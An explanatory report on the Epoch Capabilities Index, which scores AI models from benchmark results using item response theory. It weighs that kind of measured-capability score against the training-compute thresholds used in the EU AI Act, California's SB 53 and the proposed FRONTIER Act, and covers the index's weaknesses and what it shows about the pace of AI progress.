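# The Epoch Capabilities Index and the case for regulating AI by measured capability instead of training compute

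## Compute thresholds in AI law and why they are disputed

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), launched in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, is a scale of general ability for AI models. Epoch AI gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for comparing models. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scores 150.

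Most laws on advanced AI so far apply to a model, or to its developer, because of the model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Critics would rather regulate models by what they can do, and a score like the ECI is one candidate for measuring that. No known law or bill uses the index in this way. Whether one should depends partly on how well training compute works as the criterion today.

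### What a compute threshold does

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip many AI developers have used. It performs at most 312 trillion of these operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly a thousand A100s for a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand to reach 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing alone would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming cheap rental of newer chips.

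A compute threshold is an amount of training compute set by law. Developers whose models exceed it have extra duties, such as telling a regulator about the model, testing it for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and reporting accidents.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses training compute as evidence of capability. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the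 model secure.

The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include capabilities and number of users, and Article 51(3) lets it amend the threshold as technology changes. Europe's underlying test is therefore already based on capability. However, the Act has no settled way to compare models' capabilities, and Heim and Koessler judged the compute threshold to be the most concrete basis for classifying a model as posing systemic risk.

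American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps its strictest rules for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, follow SB 53. All three have been enacted, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the California law and particularly approved of its exemptions for startups.

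Congress has passed nothing comparable. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it is no longer in force. The main bill now is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's entry. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification.

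Under the bill, anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it when deploying it and must report safety incidents. Further duties depend on size:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must retain a licensed outside verifier as well.

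The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the three state laws as examples of laws the bill would preempt, or displace with federal law.

In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, Anthropic (2026) recommended a threshold ten times lower. The rules would cover developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said that the draft represents the framework's proposals. Safety advocates disliked the draft for reasons that have little to do with compute. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’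 approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would struggle to block a dangerous model. The complaint about the threshold came from people who think it covers too many companies.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect.

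Their reasons for using training compute anyway are mostly practical. Developers plan large training runs and can estimate the compute before they start, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, during training. The figure takes little work to calculate. Outsiders can also check it, because a cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how much compute its customer used, even without seeing the model's design or data. And since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most small firms and academics.

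Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute should have a modest role in regulation because it is a crude measure. It can trigger duties that are inexpensive and reversible, but expensive or irreversible duties need a better proxy. They therefore argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and that the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks. The user threshold helps the regulator decide which platforms to scrutinize, though no one thinks a platform becomes dangerous at exactly that size.

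The FRONTIER Act broadly fits this pattern. The bill uses compute to decide which developers it covers, but the Commerce Department could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The safety frameworks must also explain how the developer judges whether each model has a dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler would not use capability tests as the first filter, because the tests take more work and nobody can run them until a model exists.

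### Where the link to capability weakens

Even if a compute threshold serves only as a first filter, it has to select the right models. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, is the most detailed technical criticism on this point. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, some of which add very little training compute.

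Reasoning training is the clearest example. It comes after pre-training and teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which its writers believe to be GPT-4o plus reasoning training, though OpenAI has not published the details. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The writers guess that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. More is public about DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute.

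Heim and Koessler answered the general point before these models came out. They accepted that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They therefore argued that a regulator should choose the threshold based on finished products such as ChatGPT, and could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They also doubted that post-training methods would let a small model overtake models with orders of magnitude more pre-training, partly because some of them work better on large models.

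This reply is fairly convincing as a claim about how models rank. If all the leading developers add reasoning training, the models with the most compute can remain the most capable, and a threshold near the frontier will still cover them. The reply is a weaker defense of a fixed threshold, because the models developers can build with 10²⁵ FLOP keep getting better.

One part of their argument is out of date. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning then usually took around 1 percent as much compute and almost never more than 14 percent. By 2025, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and the essay's writers thought it could soon make up most of the total. The FRONTIER Act counts this compute, as does the EU's Act in a recital (an explanatory note to the law). Counting it corrects the total but doesn't solve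 the weighting problem, because an operation used for reasoning training counts the same as one used for pre-training, even when it improves capability far more.

The problem of distillation is harder to fix by counting compute more carefully. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability using little compute. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Current rules typically count the student's training run but not the teacher's. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, raises the same problem. In the extreme case of Microsoft's phi-4, generating such data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's order did not. Neither counts the compute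 that goes into reward models, which grade a system's answers during reinforcement learning.

Defenders of compute thresholds have a partial answer. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, so the threshold is hard to dodge deliberately. Distillation also requires a teacher model, and training a strong enough teacher will itself exceed the threshold. This argument holds when one company owns both models and is under the regulator's jurisdiction, but it is weaker when a student learns from a competitor's model, a practice common enough that Anthropic's framework asks for channels through which developers can report "distillation attacks". The student's developer may have a capable model without ever coming near the threshold.

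Models can become more capable after training if they spend more computation on each answer or if developers connect them to tools. OpenAI's o3 performs much better with tools than without, and Claude Code made Anthropic's models far better coding assistants, with no additional training, by giving them access to programming tools. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count these gains. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of the thresholds, suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. But inference compute varies with the user and the question, and no one knows it before release, so a rule that included it would lose much of the appeal of using training compute.

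The essay's conclusion is milder than its title. Its writers still expect new capabilities to appear first among the models with the most compute, and they suggest using better compute metrics alongside a wider set of evaluations. Their evidence is a much stronger argument against using an old, fixed threshold to judge how capable a model is than against using a recent threshold near the frontier only to decide which models to test.

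### How many models the lines will catch

As training compute grows, more models also pass any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models would pass each threshold. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, their 90 percent ranges contained every observed count. Their forecast dates from April 2025, when about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and two had passed 10²⁶.

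| Models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

*Median forecasts from Kumar and Manning, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. Counts are cumulative.*

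These figures are not counts of regulated models, because some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or America and some predate the rules. The forecast may also miss companies that fall under the rules because they modify someone else's model.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that Anthropic's draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though he allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. His post of 17 October 2026 is reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and Sacks argued on 30 November that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than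 small ones.

He is right about the distance. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ at the frontier and California's 10²⁶ above it. If the frontier is now around 10²⁷, both thresholds have slipped one step relative to it, and California's sits about where the EU's did then. His conclusion about startups is weaker, because Anthropic's framework exempts any developer below both of its financial thresholds, regardless of what it trains. If the bill keeps that condition, a small firm would have no obligations until it grew large. The worry applies more directly to the EU's presumption, which has no revenue condition.

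A threshold could instead rise as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That steady number would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the rule would stop covering older models as bigger ones appeared, even if the older models were just as dangerous as before.

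There is also no agreement on whether a fixed compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. But a lower threshold covers more developers, including smaller ones, and Heim and Koessler treat this as a dilemma. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would review the threshold at least every two years, taking gains in algorithmic efficiency into account, but could only raise it. Lowering it would require a new act of Congress, even if models with dangerous capabilities could be trained with little compute.

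Writers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate companies instead of individual models, for instance companies whose annual spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. The monetary thresholds in the American laws and bills partly do this already, although a cheap and dangerous model from a small company would escape them too. Anthropic proposes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ for now, but accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. The standard objection to capability thresholds is cost. Transformer wrote in 2024 that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin startups. That objection has less force against a score that can be computed from existing benchmark results.

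## How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to become saturated within one to three years, meaning that leading models all score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. A benchmark can also be too hard to tell models apart. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. Averaging each model's scores across benchmarks wouldn't help, because testers often run different models on different benchmarks. A model that took only easy tests would have a higher average than a better model that took hard ones.

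*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) sets out the method that the index uses to get around this. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov of Epoch wrote the paper with Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which funded it. The index applies the method to data that Epoch keeps updating, which now come from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights. This matters because the index ranks DeepMind's models against those of competitors.

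### The formula

The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. IRT estimates the students' ability and the difficulty of the test items together. In the index, AI models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

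C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises around that point as capability increases.

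Epoch's worked example uses WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below them. For WeirdML, 0.08 × −5.4 is about −0.43, and the model's predicted score is σ(−0.43), or about 39 percent.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
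| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models with ECI scores close to 145, but models well above that level all score near 100 percent on it, and models well below all score near zero. WeirdML separates nearby models less clearly but stays useful over a much wider range of ECI scores.

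### Linking benchmarks and fixing the scale

Epoch infers the benchmarks' difficulties from models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an old benchmark and 20 percent on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, A's capability is 22 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 36 points harder. Model B has been tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50 percent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 14 points more capable than A and should score about 97 percent on the old benchmark.

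In practice the slopes are unknown too, and every score contains some noise. Epoch therefore fits all the models and benchmarks at once and needs many overlaps of this kind. It can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common if other models connect them through shared benchmarks.

Even perfect scores would give only relative positions. If every capability and every difficulty rose by 50, each C − D would stay the same, and so would every expected score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the expected scores unchanged. Fixing two values sets the scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The index instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 20 points apart.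 The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI may revisit the two fixed scores as new models and benchmarks are released.

### The original fit and the Bayesian revision

For the paper, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, and the other results came from outside sources, whose set-ups vary. The researchers left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

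They then estimated the values with least-squares regression, minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. The fit had 253 unknowns: a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, minus the two fixed values. There were only about five scores per unknown.

In November 2026 Epoch switched from least squares to a Bayesian fit to improve the uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Least squares gives one best value for each unknown, whereas a Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values with a probability attached to each. Epoch publishes the average of these values as the model's ECI, along with a 90 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90 percent probability,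 given the data and the statistical model. The two anchors have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

The Bayesian fit assumes almost nothing beforehand about how capable a model is or how hard a benchmark is. Like the original fit, it does not use release dates, developers or training compute. This is useful for the compute debate because any relationship between ECI and compute has to come from the benchmark results.

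Epoch uses a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, to model how actual scores scatter around expected ones. The scatter is widest when the expected score is 50 percent and narrows toward either end. For example, a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50 percent has a standard deviation of 6 points at 90 percent. Epoch estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data.

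To get an ECI, a model now needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after Epoch normalizes them. Scores outside that range carry less information about a model's capability, so they don't count toward the four, but Epoch still uses them in the calculation if the model qualifies. Epoch models scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 100 percent, so it enters a perfect score as 99.9 percent. The calculation depends on the logarithm of the distance from 100 percent, so a cap of 99.99 percent would make the same perfect score raise a model's estimate more. Tim H (2026) identified this weakness in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the change.

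The revision made little difference to most models' scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an average shift of about one point among models stronger than GPT-4. The bigger change is that Epoch can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent chance for Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities account for noise and gaps in the data, but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

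Scores can also change after publication. Because Epoch fits all scores together, new results for one model can shift the score of another whose results haven't changed. Astra's ECI rose from 166 in September to 169 in November, a period in which Epoch both added data and adopted the new method.

### How well the index predicts results

Ho and colleagues compared the scores that the formula predicts with the scores that models actually got. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They had already used these scores to fit the formula, so the figures don't measure how well it would predict new ones.

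The figures measure how well a single number summarizes known results. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the rest 100 times, the estimated rate of progress hardly changed. The median was 0.54 units a year on the paper's scale, compared with the original 0.55. They are less confident in the difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these yet, and the method probably overestimates their difficulty.

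A more demanding test compares the index with a different kind of measurement, the time horizons estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time the task takes a person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take people two hours.

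Ho and colleagues fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested. For the remaining models, the line's predictions had an R² of 0.85. Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, predicted worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

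The index's agreement with the time horizon is good evidence that it measures something beyond success on its own benchmarks. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks are partly a product of the models they test. If so, the two measures could agree because they share a measurement error.

The post also compares the index to IQ and objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. Epoch describes the scale as linear, meaning that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The formula supports this only in the sense that, on any one benchmark, a ten-point gain always multiplies the ratio of marks won to marks lost by the same factor, which is a little over two on WeirdML and about eight on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight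 line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, where equal gains in capability mean equal gains in percentage points. It fitted the data about as well as the S-curve, so the fit doesn't show which spacing is right. Epoch warns that a score means nothing in isolation, and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to it.

### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model, and the errors in their predictions show where it falls short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

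In 2025, Greg Burnham analyzed almost the same data as the index uses and found that two combinations of scores explain most of the variation between models. The first is close to what the index measures. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

A single scale works less well once people are on it too. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives every model and group of people four abilities. The Lab named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

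- fluid intelligence, mainly abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks that a model works through step by step
- "legacy QA", mainly older question-and-answer benchmarks

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single number did. But the Lab had only 6 percent of the possible scores, about six for each test-taker, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. The second assumption would be awkward for a regulator because it builds in some of the progress the regulator wants to measure. The extra abilities are probably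 real, but the available data can't yet identify them without such assumptions.

Epoch has responded by publishing separate scores for particular fields. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a domain ECI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from benchmarks in one field, using the older least-squares method. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch calculates a domain score only for models that score between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in the field.

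A model's score in one field can differ enough from its overall score to change its ranking. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports that when Epoch first scored Astra, it got 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so Astra led by two points overall and trailed by three in software engineering. Epoch AI had found in May that Claude models generally do better in software engineering than their overall scores suggest and worse in mathematics, although the mathematics gap may be closing.

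Epoch scales the scores in each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Domain scores can therefore show only one-off jumps or changes in relative position, not whether mathematics is improving faster than programming.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. To calculate the Cyber ECI, Epoch therefore first refits the whole index with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks, again by least squares, and then calculates the domain score as usual. Some models have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

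The first version, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen benchmarks and shows how much such a score depends on judgment. Epoch took results from public leaderboards, the UK's AI Security Institute and developers' own reports, and read some values off published charts. It also corrected for flawed tasks. In ExploitGym, models must turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch therefore treated 65 percent as a perfect score, and found that any cap of 50 percent or higher gave similar results.

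### Problems inherited from the benchmarks

Developers may publish only the results that make a model look good. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which list scores whether they are good or bad. The Cyber ECI is more vulnerable to it because several of its benchmarks are internal tests that only OpenAI or Anthropic reports.

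Developers can also tune a model to particular benchmarks, which Epoch acknowledges may inflate some scores. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index would understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or roughly three ECI points judging by the paper's values for the two anchor models. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But a test with 19 benchmarks could miss a real effect, and three points is more than Astra's initial lead over Fable 5.1.

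Epoch acknowledges that highly specialized models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A domain ECI can correct this, but few fields have one, and someone must have run the model on enough of the relevant benchmarks.

The index also uses a model's average score on each benchmark, whereas standard IRT uses its result on each question. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to cover as many kinds of task as possible, and many benchmarks lack available question-level results. They consider question-level data a promising next step.

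Some benchmarks contain errors that make a perfect score impossible. In *The Epoch Brief* in October, Stewart (2026) announced an Epoch initiative to audit them. Results also depend on the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation a model can use for each answer. When a model has several results on the same benchmark, Epoch uses the highest, so the model's ECI reflects the best reported set-up and may overstate how well it performs in ordinary use.

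## What the index shows about the pace of AI progress and its link to compute

Despite these weaknesses, the index can track the best models over several years, which no single benchmark can do because each one saturates. The table lists some of the models that had the highest score when they came out. Epoch AI calculated these scores from data as of 1 September 2026, before it switched to the Bayesian method.

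| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
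| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top score on the index rises in steps. No model in Epoch's data from the two months after Fable 5 beat its score, though Claude Opus 5 came within a point. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October put five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 166 and 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it in the top two.

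A model with a record score can still fall short of what an employer expects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. In an earlier round with 11 tasks, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results.

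### Why published scores move

GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166, which Barry and Lee reported in mid-September, to 169 by 23 October. Epoch announced the Bayesian method more than two weeks after that, so the new method is unlikely to have caused the rise. New benchmark results, either for Astra or for other models in the joint fit, are a more likely cause. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 over the same weeks.

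Older scores also change, usually by less. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By September 2026, its score was 153.1 and the interval was about half as wide.

Astra's three points equal about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate. A rule covering models that score 168 or higher would have excluded Astra in September but included it in October, although the model had not changed.

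### How fast the frontier rises

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set records and found growth of 0.55 units a year on their paper's raw scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their ECI scores differ by 20 points, so one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points and the trend is about 13 ECI points a year. The conversion is approximate because the two scales come from different data.

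They also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the trend up to that point. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date to make the test hard. OpenAI released the first reasoning models that month, and a straight line fitted to earlier results couldn't account for the new training method. Every later record in the data belongs to a reasoning model.

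The researchers then allowed the line's slope to change once, at the date that best fit the data. That date was April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI found a nearly identical change on the ECI scale, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after, using data from December 2021 onward. It warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

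METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024. Epoch estimated a 40 percent acceleration starting in October, while Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a 75 percent speed-up. The agreement between the index and METR's time horizons is encouraging, though both could share a measurement error, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Progress could have taken shapes other than a single bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, scored each on how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. It did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning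 models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from these data whether growth is still speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch therefore cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

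In its September update, Epoch AI put growth at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The line for reasoning models also starts almost five points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The slope ratio, meaning the recent rate divided by the earlier rate, is a little over 2 on these figures. Across the various analyses, estimates of recent growth range from 14 to 16 points a year. Estimates of earlier growth vary proportionally more, from 6 to 8, and the ratio is sensitive to that number. Few strong models date from that earlier period, and the interval for GPT-4's score spans nine points.

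More computing power is probably not the main reason for the speed-up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capability growth therefore sped up while growth in new capacity slowed. The comparison is loose, because the world's supply of chips is not the same as the compute used in any one training run, but it fits the view that new training methods were the main cause.

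### Whether progress is accelerating again

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, well above the trend line for reasoning models. Extended to 12 November, the line reaches 168.0, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is near the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but point out that this is only one score.

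The comparison is also mismatched, because the line is fitted to scores from 1 September, whereas Fable 5.2's score comes from later data and the new method. Astra's first score of 166 was almost exactly on the line for mid-September, and its revised score was three points above it. If other recent models' scores have risen in the same way, a refitted line would be higher and Fable 5.2 would stand out less.

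Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how soon the method could detect a real acceleration. They generated benchmark scores, with random noise, for a scenario in which capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast while new benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. The method estimated capabilities from these scores alone, fit a line with one bend to the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if growth after the bend was enough faster than before.

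The method detected the doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when noise was at the baseline level and all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly any easier to detect than a doubling.

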